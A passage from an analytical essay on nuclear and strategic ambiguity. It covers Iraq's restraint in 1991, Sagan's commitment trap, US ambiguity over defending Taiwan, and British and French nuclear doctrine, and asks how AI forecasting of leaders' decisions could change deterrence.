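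The captured records also show Iraqi leaders trying to predict American decisions. A draft speech for Saddam from August 1990 gave several reasons why the United States might not use nuclear weapons, including world opinion, pollution of the oil fields, and Iraq's ability to retaliate against American forces or Israel. In October Izzat al-Duri, a member of Saddam's inner circle, suggested that after six or seven months of inconclusive war the Americans might drop nuclear bombs on two or three cities. That month a committee studied what a 20-kiloton bomb would do to Baghdad. In November Aziz warned that using chemical weapons would give the Americans "an excuse for a nuclear attack", and in December the government rehearsed evacuating one of Baghdad's suburbs. If Bush had really ruled out nuclear weapons, the Iraqis were overestimating the danger, and a better forecast would have removed one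 of their reasons for restraint.

Aziz spoke two months before Baker's warning, and *Iraq versus the United States* infers that Iraqi leaders had reached this conclusion independently. But they had heard other hints. The August draft was a response to an American politician, probably Senator Sam Nunn, who had refused to rule out tactical nuclear weapons. In October the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, said a chemical attack would bring a response that would "completely destroy" Iraq. Aziz's remark is therefore evidence against the importance of the January warning, but not of nuclear ambiguity in general.

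One of several rival explanations is that Saddam feared for his regime, as Baker intended. However, David Palkki, who helped run the American archive of captured Iraqi records, said in the Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010) that Saddam had believed since the late 1970s that Washington wanted to topple him. Buch and Sagan's *Why Saddam never used chemical arms* (2013) adds that Baker had earlier threatened regime change if Iraq stayed in Kuwait. If Saddam expected to be overthrown anyway, the warning gave him little reason to refrain from using chemical weapons.

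Israel, rather than the American warning, may have deterred Saddam. None of the 88 modified Scud missiles that Iraq fired at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain carried a chemical warhead, and the commander of Israel's air force attributed this to fear of Israeli retaliation. Chemical weapons may also have been impractical on the battlefield. Pike noted that Iraq's front-line troops had poor protective gear, that desert conditions were unfavorable, and that coalition forces found no chemical weapons in the Kuwaiti theater. These battlefield problems do not explain why Iraq didn't put chemical warheads on missiles aimed at distant cities. Kamel had told Saddam in January that all the chemical and biological weapons were ready.

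Buch and Sagan think Saddam was saving his chemical and biological weapons as a last resort, to deter a nuclear attack and a coalition march on Baghdad. In mid-January he named Riyadh, Jeddah and "all the Israeli cities" as targets but said he would attack them only in "great necessity". After his capture he told interrogators that he would have been "called stupid" for using such weapons when Iraq's sovereignty was not in danger. On this account, the coalition's decision to stop at freeing Kuwait may have restrained him more than any warning did. The Iraq Survey Group, which investigated Iraq's weapons programs after the 2003 invasion, found that Saddam thought his arsenal had kept the coalition from going further, so leaders on both sides believed their threats had worked.

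Palkki concluded that the nuclear threat, the threat to the regime and technical difficulties do not fully explain Iraq's restraint, even together. It is therefore uncertain what Iraq would have done if it could have predicted Bush's decisions perfectly. If Saddam saw little to gain from a chemical attack while his regime was safe, he might have held back even knowing that the nuclear threat was a bluff.

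### The commitment trap

Sagan argued that a nuclear bluff is dangerous because a leader may later feel obliged to carry it out, a problem he called the commitment trap. He reasoned that a rival can estimate most of what makes a threat credible before a crisis begins: the interests at stake, the military losses retaliation would bring, the leader's general reputation, and whether other countries would accept retaliation as legitimate. A hint about nuclear weapons should not change these estimates, since a bluffer would drop the same hint. It does increase the damage to the leader's reputation, and the country's, if the leader does nothing after a challenge. A threat therefore deters by making retaliation more likely, and it may lead a president to use nuclear weapons when he otherwise would not have.

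An example with invented numbers shows how the trap works. Suppose a president thinks that answering a chemical attack with nuclear weapons would do his country 50 units of harm, by breaking the taboo on their use and encouraging other states to build them. He thinks a conventional response would do 30 units, so he prefers it. But if he has already hinted at nuclear retaliation, a conventional response may also make him look like he was bluffing. If he puts that damage at 25 units, the total for a conventional response rises to 55, and he chooses nuclear weapons. A forecaster who knew his preferences perfectly before he made the threat would have wrongly predicted a conventional response.

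Sagan's main historical example is the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962, President John F. Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. When he learned in October that the missiles were there, he told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." Having said otherwise, he thought that doing nothing would increase the risks. This is good evidence that even a vague warning can commit a leader to act, though it left Kennedy free to choose a naval blockade over an air attack.

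A trace of the same pressure appeared in 1991. Secretary of Defense Richard Cheney asked how many tactical nuclear weapons it would take to destroy a division of Iraq's Republican Guard, and analysts reportedly answered seventeen. Cheney later said he wanted to know what would happen if "we have to follow through on our threat". Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, dismissed calls for nuclear planning.

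The same war provides the clearest evidence against the trap. Bush had said he would not tolerate the burning of the oil fields and had secretly made regime change the penalty, yet he did not impose it when Iraq burned them. He may have felt little pressure to do so because Iraq had just suffered a crushing defeat, which he could present as the "terrible price". The case still fits Snyder and Borghard's finding that vague wording lets leaders avoid carrying out a threat.

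Clinton administration officials valued ambiguity for that reason. Sagan objected that a threat is credible only if the rival thinks the president would feel bound by it. The defense analyst David Gompert argued that nuclear retaliation for a biological attack might make future attacks less likely, in which case being bound to retaliate would do less harm. Sagan answered that retaliation might instead lead many more countries to build nuclear weapons. In *Correspondence*, a later reply to critics, he accepted that nuclear threats can improve deterrence and asked whether the improvement was worth a greater chance of nuclear use.

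Sagan also expected the memoirs to make the trap worse. Once rivals knew that Bush had been bluffing, later presidents would have a reason to make more explicit threats, which would bind them more tightly. AI forecasts that exposed bluffs could have the same effect before any memoirs appeared. Sagan's remedy was to promise devastating conventional retaliation. American leaders would want to carry out that promise, so an accurate forecast would make it more convincing.

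He also warned of an accidental launch. Fear of a nuclear strike gave Saddam a reason to let a special missile unit fire its chemical and biological warheads on its own authority if nuclear weapons destroyed Baghdad, and there is some evidence that he did so. On 28 January 1991, American bombs hit an ammunition bunker near Basra. The explosion was so large that the Soviet and Israeli governments asked Washington whether it had been nuclear. An Iraqi missile officer could have mistaken it for a nuclear strike, however well Saddam understood Bush.

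### From intentions to actions

When Bush ruled out nuclear retaliation, Iraq had not gassed any American soldiers. Sagan thought that a biological attack that killed thousands of people in a city might lead a president to consider nuclear weapons, whatever he had intended before. A challenger therefore has to predict what the defender will choose after the challenger has defied its threat and killed its people, which the defender may not know in advance either.

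Even perfect knowledge of a leader's intentions is of limited use in predicting the response, because the leader may have a change of mind. In the worked example with nuclear stakes and an even chance of opposition, the challenger would attack only if its forecast was more than 96 percent accurate. If leaders reversed their private decisions one time in ten after a rival defied them, a system that always identified those decisions correctly would predict the response only 90 percent of the time. A challenger who understood this would not attack. But if it assumed that leaders always do what they privately intend, it would attack whenever the system reported a bluff, and would face nuclear retaliation one time in ten.

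## American ambiguity over defending Taiwan

In 1991 Bush had made a private decision that Iraq could, in principle, have discovered. Perhaps no president has ever decided, even privately, whether the United States would fight for Taiwan, a self-governing island that Beijing claims. Washington uses this ambiguity to restrain Taiwan's government as well as China's.

### What the law requires

In January 1979 the United States recognized the Communist government in Beijing and gave notice that it would end its 1954 defense treaty with Taiwan. Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act that spring to replace the treaty. The Act's policy section, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan*, calls any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by force, boycott or embargo a threat to regional peace and "of grave concern to the United States". It also commits the United States to provide Taiwan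 with defensive arms and to maintain its own capacity to resist force or coercion against the island.

None of this is a promise to fight, since a country can have the capacity to resist an attack and choose not to use it. If a danger arises, the president must promptly inform Congress. The president and Congress then "shall determine, in accordance with constitutional processes, appropriate action", according to the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives. The law does not specify that action, which could be a naval war, economic sanctions or a diplomatic protest.

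In 1982 President Ronald Reagan gave Taiwan the Six Assurances, including one that the United States had not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales to the island. In 2021 Congress called the Taiwan Relations Act and the assurances "the foundation" of U.S. relations with Taiwan, in a statement reproduced by the federal archive GovInfo (2024).

### Deterring two governments at once

American officials want Beijing to fear that an attack would bring the United States into the war, and Taipei to fear that a declaration of independence would leave it to fight alone. In April 2001, President George W. Bush said he would do "whatever it took" to help Taiwan defend itself. In December 2003, sitting beside China's premier, he criticized Taiwan's president for seeming willing to change the status quo unilaterally.

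In the early 2000s Brett Benson and Emerson Niou, another political scientist, used game theory to analyze the policy as an attempt to deter both sides at once. A much simpler version than theirs, with invented numbers, shows how a doubtful promise can work better than a firm one. As in the earlier worked example, suppose China gains 40 from an unopposed conquest, loses 60 in a war, and so attacks if it thinks the chance of American intervention, *q*, is below 0.4. Suppose also that China would always attack if Taiwan declared independence, because accepting the declaration would cost it more than a war. Taiwan gains 20 from a declaration if American forces come to its aid and loses 60 if they do not. Declaring independence is then worth, on average,

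20*q* − 60(1 − *q*),

which is positive only when *q* is above 0.75. Any value between 0.4 and 0.75 keeps the peace. If American help were certain, Taiwan would declare independence and China would attack. If it were out of the question, China would attack without waiting for a declaration.

Such a range does not always exist. If a successful declaration were worth 100 to Taiwan, Taiwan would take the risk at any *q* above 0.375, and no single value of *q* would restrain both governments.

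Washington could also make its help conditional. An essay from the National Bureau of Asian Research describes strategic ambiguity as "conditional clarity" about when intervention would be appropriate. If the chance of American help were 0.9 after an unprovoked attack and 0.3 after an attack prompted by a declaration of independence, Beijing would not attack and Taipei would not declare independence. But Taipei could take many steps short of a declaration, such as holding a referendum or adopting a new constitution, and Washington would have to decide which ones forfeit its protection. Taipei might also doubt that an American president would stand by while China conquered a democracy.

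Forecasts can lead either China or Taiwan to upset this balance. With *q* at 0.5, China attacks after a "yield" forecast once the system's accuracy passes 0.6. If Taiwan has the same system, it declares independence after a "fight" forecast once accuracy passes 0.75. If both have the system and its accuracy is 0.8, every forecast therefore leads one of them to break the peace. The chance of a war between China and the United States is then 0.5, compared with 0.1 if only China has the forecasts.

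That result probably exaggerates the danger from Taipei. Taiwan's recent presidents have said that the island is already independent and has no need to declare it, so it may gain little from a declaration. Its people are also unsure of American help. In polls over the past five years, about half of them expected the United States to send soldiers if China invaded, according to ABC News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026).

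### What presidents have said

In 1995 Chinese officials asked Joseph Nye, an American assistant secretary of defense, what Washington would do in a crisis over Taiwan. Nye answered that neither side knew, because it would depend on the circumstances. Most administrations have kept to some version of this answer.

President Joe Biden repeatedly departed from this ambiguity. When a reporter asked in May 2022 whether he was willing to get involved militarily to defend Taiwan, he said "yes". The White House quickly said that policy had not changed (Benson, 2022, *Why it makes sense for the U.S. to not commit*). That September, Biden told CBS that American forces would defend the island against "an unprecedented attack", and his staff again said that policy was the same. Beijing could read these episodes as evidence that Biden had revealed his real intention or that his government had not agreed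 on one.

President Donald Trump has gone back to refusing to say whether the United States would defend Taiwan. In February 2025 he told reporters that he never commented on the subject. In November 2025 he told CBS, "You'll find out if it happens," and added that the Chinese knew the consequences. By then the State Department had removed from its website a sentence saying that the United States did not support Taiwan's independence.

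In May 2026 Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing. On the flight home he told reporters that Xi had asked him directly whether he would defend Taiwan, and that he had replied, "I don't talk about that." He said that only he knew the answer. Senate Democrats' transcript, *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026), also records him saying that he had made "no commitment either way" and that the last thing the country needed was "a war that's 9,500 miles away". He had discussed arms sales with Xi in detail, and when a reporter brought up Reagan's 1982 assurance, he said that the 1980s were a long time ago. He told Fox News that "nothing's changed" in American policy, but also that he did not want Taiwan to "go independent" and draw the United States into a war.

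Before Xi's visit to Washington that September, allies in Asia worried that Trump might soften his support for Taiwan in return for an economic deal, according to AsiaOne's *US allies fret over how Trump might play his Taiwan hand* (2026). Trump made no such definite concession. He said afterward that he and Xi had not talked about Taiwan much and that Xi "understands very much how I feel", but he did not say what his view was. Chew (2026), in *Trump and Xi didn’t ‘talk much’ about Taiwan*, noted that the White House fact sheet on the summit did not mention Taiwan. On 25 September the American ambassador to Beijing said that US policy on Taiwan had not changed, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

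The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the United States must "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid "great turbulence", according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). China's state news agency reported that Trump had said the United States does not support Taiwan's independence, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). In September, Xi had asked Washington to go further and *oppose* independence, which would move it from neutrality about the outcome to Beijing's side of the dispute.

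As of late November 2026, the official policy is still to arm Taiwan without saying whether American forces would defend it, but the evidence about what the president would do has changed. Biden's remarks would have raised most forecasters' estimates of the chance that the United States would intervene, and Trump's remarks about distance and war would probably lower them.

### What Beijing would have to predict

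A Chinese forecaster would need to predict more than a single leader's choice. The earlier distinction between hidden decisions, decisions not yet made, and events that no leader controls shows where AI might help.

| What Beijing must predict | Main source of uncertainty | Evidence a model could learn from |
|---|---|---|
| The president's choice | Hidden or not yet made | Many statements, few comparable decisions |
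| Congress's reaction | Not yet made | Many recorded votes and speeches |
| Japan's choice | Not yet made | Laws, debates and exercises, but no precedent |
| Forces available at the time | Partly hidden, partly dependent on other events | Satellite images, budgets and deliveries |
| Accidents and first clashes | No leader controls them | Very little |

If Trump is right that he alone knows the answer, his decision is hidden, and the best evidence of it would be something he had told an adviser. But he may not want to admit that he hasn't decided. *US Policy on Taiwan and the Perils of 'Strategic Ambiguity'*, published by the British defense institute RUSI, suggests that he might have to choose whether to order an American submarine to sink Chinese landing ships. A president could easily feel differently about that order when he had to make the decision than he did in an interview.

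A model would have a huge number of Trump's words to learn from but very few decisions comparable to defending Taiwan. His remarks about a distant war suggest that he would stay out. His bombing of Iran suggests that he will use force when he thinks it will work, but Iran had no nuclear weapons, and a reporter on the May flight cited a Pentagon estimate that China has 600. Neither his remarks nor the bombing is much help in predicting whether he would go to war with a nuclear power. Whatever a model learned about Trump would also lose most of its value when his term ends in January 2029.

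The forecast would also depend on what China did. A blockade would give a president time to try sanctions or naval escorts, whereas missile strikes on American bases in Japan would kill Americans and make intervention very likely. Beijing would need a separate forecast for each of its plans. Striking the bases first would weaken the American response, so the plan with the best military prospects might also be the one most likely to bring in the United States.

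Congress is probably the easiest part of the American government to predict, because its members vote and speak in public. But it may also matter least at the start of a war, because the War Powers Resolution of 1973 lets a president fight for about 60 days without its approval. Congress therefore has more influence on whether a war continues than on whether American forces join it.

Japan hosts the American bases closest to Taiwan, and the United States has agreed to consult Japan before launching combat operations from them. A 2015 law lets Japan fight alongside an ally if an attack on that ally threatens Japan's own survival. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese use of force against Taiwan could be such a case, and China responded angrily. Her statement helps forecasters, but Japan has never used the law in this way. Japan's decision would also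 depend heavily on the American one, so a forecaster who was wrong about one would probably be wrong about the other.

The military balance leaves the most physical evidence. Chinese analysts can count ships from satellites and follow arms deliveries in the news. ABC News reported in November 2026 that Taiwan's undelivered orders of American arms came to almost $30 billion. A Taiwanese defense expert said that supplies of some missiles Taiwan had ordered were low because American forces were using the same ones against Iran. An analyst could estimate those stocks fairly well today, but forecasting them two years ago would have required foreseeing the war with Iran.

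A collision between warships during a blockade, or a missile that hit the wrong target, could also start a war. This threat that leaves something to chance would remain even if Beijing could perfectly predict the president's decisions.

### What is known about Chinese forecasting tools

Published Chinese experiments mostly concern predicting commanders in battle. The Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting* reports that Prophet 1.0, a program developed at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, beat human teams seven to one in a 2017 war game and won another contest three to one that December. The possible moves and the conditions for winning are fixed in such games, whereas an American president deciding whether to fight for Taiwan is not limited to a set list of options.

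The military experiment with commercial language models that Cronin cited was closer to forecasting what people do. iHLS's *China's New AI Model Predicts Movements on the Battlefield* describes how it reportedly worked. Researchers gave a military AI system large amounts of sensor data and reports from frontline units. The system passed these to Baidu's Ernie and iFlytek's Spark, two Chinese chatbots similar to ChatGPT, as text or images. It then wrote follow-up prompts for tasks such as combat simulation without human help. The aim was to predict what human enemies might do. This was a research project, and predicting an enemy unit's next move is a much narrower problem than predicting whether its government will enter a war.

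Another group built an AI "commander" at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang. Chen reported in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that the researchers modeled it on human commanders, including their experience, personality and flaws. It has supreme command in large computer war games, but the researchers keep it in the laboratory because only the Communist Party's Central Military Commission may mobilize China's armed forces. The AI imitates Chinese commanders, and the same method might produce an imitation American president to play against. But a military knows far more about its own officers' habits than about a foreign president's, and it can interview its officers.

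China also has StarSee, a system that combines intelligence with a picture of the battlefield to help commanders decide what to do. Defense One (2025) describes similar products from a smaller firm, U-Tenet, including Tianji, a "decision-making brain" for operational planning and intelligence analysis. These tools are meant for real operations, but their published purpose is to help run a military campaign, so they are not evidence that Beijing can forecast an American decision to intervene.

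*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Some were for software to predict social unrest and political tensions from news, social media and business data. One was for forecasting "the future direction" of certain types of events, and another was for helping commanders plan a response to major international events. These requests are the clearest evidence that China's military wants to predict political events as well as battles.

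It is much weaker evidence that the military can do so. Most of the requests involved small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes. The records do not show which proposals led to working systems or whether anyone uses them. Probasco and colleagues also could not examine classified projects, which presumably include the most sensitive work on foreign leaders.

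Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* reports that in December 2024 a state-owned defense research institute applied for a patent on training a military language model with informants' reports, intercepted communications and satellite data. Such a model could in principle find evidence of a hidden decision that does not appear in public statements, though a patent application shows only that someone has designed the system. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, an article in the newsletter China: Technosphere, reports that Chinese units already use a military language model launched in 2023 to speed up decisions, and lists its uses as planning, allocating forces and analyzing intelligence.

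There is good evidence of laboratory experiments on AI prediction of adversary decisions and of demand for it, and some evidence that militaries use decision-support software. There is no public evidence that Chinese leaders have a working system for predicting whether an American president would fight over Taiwan.

A system that relied on public sources would also have to weigh Biden's "yes" against his staff's corrections and determine whether the State Department's deleted sentence meant anything. Probasco and colleagues warn that if China comes to rely on such software, the United States will have to find new ways to send credible signals. The software might give a speech meant for Xi less weight than thousands of routine news reports.

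It is unclear who would question a bad forecast. China's official military newspaper regularly insists that human commanders keep the final authority, according to the website War on the Rocks. But on 24 January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. If the remaining generals are afraid to contradict Xi, they may also be reluctant to dispute a forecast he likes. According to the procurement study, the military wants these tools partly because it distrusts its own officers' judgment, and that distrust would make it harder for officers to overrule the software.

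### Whether to replace ambiguity with a commitment

Supporters of an explicit promise to defend Taiwan think ambiguity suited a period when China was weaker. Brookings' *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* argues that the old basis for American policy no longer holds, and that Washington should review the policy from the beginning and keep ambiguity only if it still serves American interests. According to ChinaTalk's *Strategic ambiguity vs clarity*, one argument for a commitment is that Australia, Japan, South Korea and the Philippines might follow with promises of their own. RUSI objects that ambiguity leaves a president to choose in a hurry between a major war and the loss of Taiwan. A commitment would make the president face that choice earlier, when there was time to build up forces and consult allies.

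One argument for ambiguity is that it reduces the risk of entanglement, which is why Benson opposed a firm commitment in 2022. Ambiguity also keeps Washington flexible. ChinaTalk argues that hiding America's intentions makes Chinese leaders cautious, and that ambiguity deserves some credit for limiting China's military to "gray zone" pressure, meaning harassment short of war. This last claim is hard to test, since China may have held back because it was not ready to invade, or because a war would have wrecked its economy whatever the United States did.

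Better Chinese prediction of American decisions most directly weakens the argument about hidden intentions. If presidents have already decided whether to defend Taiwan, and their words and actions reveal it, software may eventually detect the decision. If they have not decided, the argument still holds, because a well-calibrated system would give close to even odds and Beijing would know no more than it does now. The main danger in that case is a system that confidently predicts from the same evidence that the United States will stay out.

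Unpredictability alone is not enough to deter Beijing, however. Wang (2025) argues in *Strategic Ambiguity or Strategic Clarity* that Trump's transactional approach makes policy on Taiwan less predictable and the strait potentially more volatile. Beijing might find a president very hard to read and still put the chance of intervention at only 0.3, too low to deter it in the example.

How prediction affects a public promise to defend Taiwan depends on whether the promise changes what presidents would do. Suppose it raised the true chance of intervention from 0.5 to 0.9, because breaking it would badly damage America's other alliances. Before acting on a prediction that the United States would yield, China would then need forecasts that were more than 93 percent accurate, rather than 60 percent. Better forecasts would also usually predict that the United States would keep its promise. If the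 promise changed only the wording of speeches, a good forecasting system would eventually show that, and Washington would have risked its reputation for little extra protection.

Trump's dismissal of the 1982 assurance suggests that one president's promise may not bind another for long. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but it would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and China might be tempted to attack before it took effect. A firm promise would also bring back the risk that Taiwan declares independence, since a 0.9 chance of American help is enough for it to do so in the example. The promise would therefore have to exclude a war that Taiwan provoked. Forecasts might help if they persuaded Taipei that Washington would stay out of such a war. Wang notes that Washington does not face a strict choice between ambiguity and clarity, and this conditional promise lies between the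 two.

Arming Taiwan makes the forecast less important. Suppose the island's own defenses would reduce China's payoff from an invasion by 30, whether or not Americans came. China's gain from conquest without American intervention would fall from 40 to 10, and it would attack only if it thought the chance of intervention was below about 14 percent. If it started from even odds, it would need a forecast more than 86 percent accurate before it would attack. But these defenses depend partly on the president. In November 2026 the White House was still holding up a $14 billion package of missiles, air defenses and anti-drone weapons, which Trump had called a "negotiating chip" with Beijing.

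## British and French nuclear doctrine

Britain and France say they would use nuclear weapons in extreme circumstances, but they do not say which circumstances count. Their ambiguity is mostly about how serious an attack would have to be, and less about whether they would respond to one that serious. By contrast, American presidents will not say whether they would fight for Taiwan at all.

### France's vital interests

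France threatens nuclear retaliation against any state that attacks its "vital interests", and no president has ever said exactly what those are. President Emmanuel Macron gave the latest statement of doctrine in a speech on 2 March 2026 at Île Longue, the base for France's nuclear-armed submarines. He said that France had left its vital interests undefined on purpose and that its red lines could not be legible to others (Macron, 2026, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*). Those interests cover all French territory, including overseas, and extend beyond France's borders. Macron asked whether anyone could imagine a threat to the survival of France's closest partners that did not affect France.

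According to Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026), Charles de Gaulle also kept the definition vague, and Macron's speech clarified French doctrine more than it changed it. The French Ministry for the Armed Forces explains in *La dissuasion nucléaire française* that the ambiguity is meant to complicate an aggressor's calculations and make the deterrent harder to circumvent.

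Macron ordered more warheads, the first increase since 1992 according to CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech*, and said France would stop publishing the size of its arsenal. He also introduced "forward deterrence", under which allies can join French nuclear exercises and France can temporarily send nuclear-capable aircraft to their territory. Britain, Germany and seven other countries have shown interest in it. Macron also called for more European missile warning, air defense and long-range conventional weapons, so that Europe could manage a war below the nuclear threshold.

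The French president alone would still decide whether to use the weapons. Macron refused to give the partners a firm guarantee, arguing that it would lower the nuclear threshold and reduce adversaries' uncertainty. The ministry adds that France's vital interests in Europe are not limited to the countries taking part. Pincé (2026), in *Européanisation de la dissuasion*, likewise argues that vital interests can no longer be defined purely by geography. A forecaster therefore cannot determine the French threshold from a map or a list of partners.

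French doctrine also accounts for the risk that its ambiguity might mislead a rival. If a state misjudged France's vital interests and attacked, France could carry out a single nuclear strike to warn that the conflict had changed in nature.

### When, how and at what scale

According to the UK Government's August 2026 booklet *The UK's nuclear deterrent*, Britain would think about nuclear use only in an extreme situation in which it had to defend itself or its NATO allies. The government maintains "deliberate ambiguity about precisely when, how, and at what scale" it would use them. Only the prime minister can authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

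A rival therefore has to guess the size of a British response as well as what would trigger it. In May 2026 a member of parliament asked about tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on a battlefield. The defense minister Luke Pollard answered that Britain does not divide its weapons into strategic and tactical (Pollard (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons*). The UK Government also stopped giving figures for its operational stockpile with its *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* (2021). Professor Andrew Futter told a UK parliamentary committee that he did not know exactly why the government had done so.

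The same review called Britain's resolve "beyond doubt". This fits Schelling's advice that a defender should not keep a rival guessing about the defender's motivation. Both countries also limit their ambiguity by promising not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that ambiguity is aimed mainly at nuclear-armed states such as Russia.

### The letters of last resort

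A prime minister who dies in a surprise attack cannot order retaliation, so each one writes down in advance what should happen. According to The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews*, a new prime minister consults the country's top military adviser and writes four identical letters by hand, one for each missile submarine. Each crew keeps its letter in a safe inside another safe. The letter applies only if an attack has killed or incapacitated both the prime minister and a designated deputy, which the submarine's commander must establish over several days. According to Arms Control Wonk (2007), one of the last tests is whether BBC Radio 4's *Today* program has gone silent.

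The government has never published the options. Pashby's *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* quotes a 2016 *Guardian* report that listed four: retaliate, use your own judgment, go to Australia, or "Put yourself under the command of the US, if it is still there". When Pashby's publication asked the Ministry of Defence in July 2026, the ministry replied that it had no documents on the options and that nobody keeps superseded letters.

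When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters of last resort unopened so that nobody learns what the orders were. Forecasters therefore have no record of how often prime ministers chose to retaliate. If such a record showed that most had not, a rival might doubt that the current letter orders retaliation.

The letters are a clear case of a decision that a leader has already made and hidden, so in principle a good enough model could predict their contents. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has a long public record. According to Forces News' *What could Andy Burnham prime minister mean defence and armed forces*, he consistently voted in parliament to renew Trident, Britain's submarine-launched nuclear missile system. By the end of July he had announced £8.4 billion for nuclear submarines (Prime Minister's Office, *Burnham drives defence to deliver security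 and growth in every postcode*, 2026).

This evidence shows that Burnham wants Britain to have nuclear weapons. It reveals much less about his letter, because someone can support having the weapons to deter an attack but see no point in using them once deterrence has failed. Denis Healey, defense secretary in the 1960s, seems to have thought this way. He later said he would not have ordered retaliation even if a Soviet attack had destroyed Britain, according to The American Prospect's *Human Button* (2008). James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, said he would have retaliated. Both were senior Labour ministers in governments that kept the deterrent, so a model trained on their public records would probably have put them in the same class.

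Secret records might not have helped either. Healey hid his view during nuclear exercises in order to keep his job, so a spy who read the exercise reports would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The best remaining evidence is what a prime minister tells a spouse, a close friend or the military adviser.

Nobody could check such a model's accuracy, because there are no opened letters to compare with its forecasts. If retaliation and restraint were equally likely beforehand, even a model that was right 90 percent of the time would leave a 10 percent chance of retaliation after a forecast of restraint. That is well above the 4 percent chance that deterred the challenger in the nuclear version of the worked example. Even reading the letter might not reveal whether retaliation would follow, since two of the four reported options leave the decision to the commander or to Washington.

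### Three governments instead of one

NATO has argued since 1974 that British and French nuclear forces strengthen the alliance's deterrence in their own right. At its 2016 Warsaw summit, it said this was because separate decision-making centers complicate an adversary's calculations. An adversary that expects the American president to back down must still consider how the British prime minister and the French president might respond.

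Suppose a Russian leader considering an attack on a NATO member thinks there is a 10 percent chance that each of the American, British and French governments would respond with nuclear weapons. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none responds is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, so the chance of at least one nuclear response is about 27 percent. If each government's chance is only 2 percent, the chance of at least one response is about 6 percent. If it takes a 4 percent chance of a nuclear response to deter the leader, none of the three governments would deter the attack alone in this second case, but together they would.

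Separate decisions also make prediction harder, because the challenger needs all three governments to hold back. If each has a 10 percent chance of responding, a challenger facing one of them could act on a "yield" forecast once its system was more than about 73 percent accurate. If it faced all three, it would need a "yield" forecast for each from a system more than about 89 percent accurate.

These results assume that the three leaders would decide independently, which is doubtful. They would be consulting each other and reacting to the same attack, probably using shared intelligence. In 1995 Britain and France declared that they could not imagine a threat to the vital interests of one that did not also threaten the other's. In their Northwood Declaration of July 2025 they said their forces were "independent" but could be "coordinated", and a joint steering group first met that December.

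The table shows how much this matters. The middle column gives the results if the three governments all make the same choice half the time and decide independently the rest of the time.

| Chance for each government | Independent decisions | Same choice half the time | Always the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.1% | 18.6% | 10% |
| 2% | 5.9% | 3.9% | 2% |

With 2 percent chances, even this partial link brings the total just below the 4 percent threshold, and the challenger attacks.

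In January 2026 Pollard told parliament that coordination between London and Paris would further complicate adversaries' calculations. This could be true if coordination made the governments bolder. A single joint decision with a 6 percent chance of a nuclear response would deter about as well as three independent 2 percent chances. But if coordination only made the governments more likely to agree, it would lower the total chance of a response. Too little coordination is also risky. In *The Archipelago and the Umbrella*, Stokes (2026) warns that France and its NATO allies could send fragmented signals.

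Critics also question whether Britain's force is separate from America's. Rethinking Security's *The three myths that drive the UK's nuclear juggernaut* (2026) points out that Britain leases its missiles from a pool it shares with the US Navy, sends its submarines to Georgia for heavy missile maintenance, and relies on American fire-control and navigation systems. If the United States stopped cooperating, the British force would probably weaken over months or years rather than be unable to launch in a crisis. The British government maintains that the force is fully independent in operation. Britain's new F-35A jets could also carry American nuclear bombs, but these would stay under American control and so would not add another center of decision. France builds its own warheads and missiles and takes no part in NATO's nuclear planning, so its decision is probably the most independent of the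 three.

The challenger's forecasts would not be independent either, because it would probably use the same software and many of the same sources for all three leaders. If the software underestimated how strongly democracies react to an attack on an ally, it could be wrong about Washington, London and Paris at once, and three matching forecasts should reassure the challenger much less than they seemed to.

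### Clearer thresholds and no first use

Some critics want Britain to say more about its threshold. The Arms Control Association's *How Will the Labour Party Shape UK Nuclear Weapons Policy?* argues that Britain's deliberate ambiguity conflicts with its promise to be transparent about doctrine, and that more openness would help the government show that its plans are lawful and ethical. A clearer threshold could also prevent an attacker from crossing it by mistake.

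A more far-reaching proposal is a no-first-use pledge, a promise to use nuclear weapons only after an opponent has used them. In its 2019 defense white paper, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), China pledges not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". Langford's *UK keeps nuclear weapons first use ambiguity* reports that the Welsh peer Lord Wigley told the House of Lords that keeping the option of answering a conventional attack with nuclear weapons was morally unacceptable.

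Lord Coaker replied for the government that it was keeping the position Britain had held for decades. According to the House of Commons Library, Britain has not made a no-first-use pledge because a hostile state might then calculate that it could launch a large conventional, chemical or biological attack without risking a nuclear response. In *China*, a parliamentary answer from March, Carns (2026) said that Britain does not find China's no-first-use pledge credible, because a nuclear-armed state in extreme circumstances would almost certainly be willing to use its weapons.

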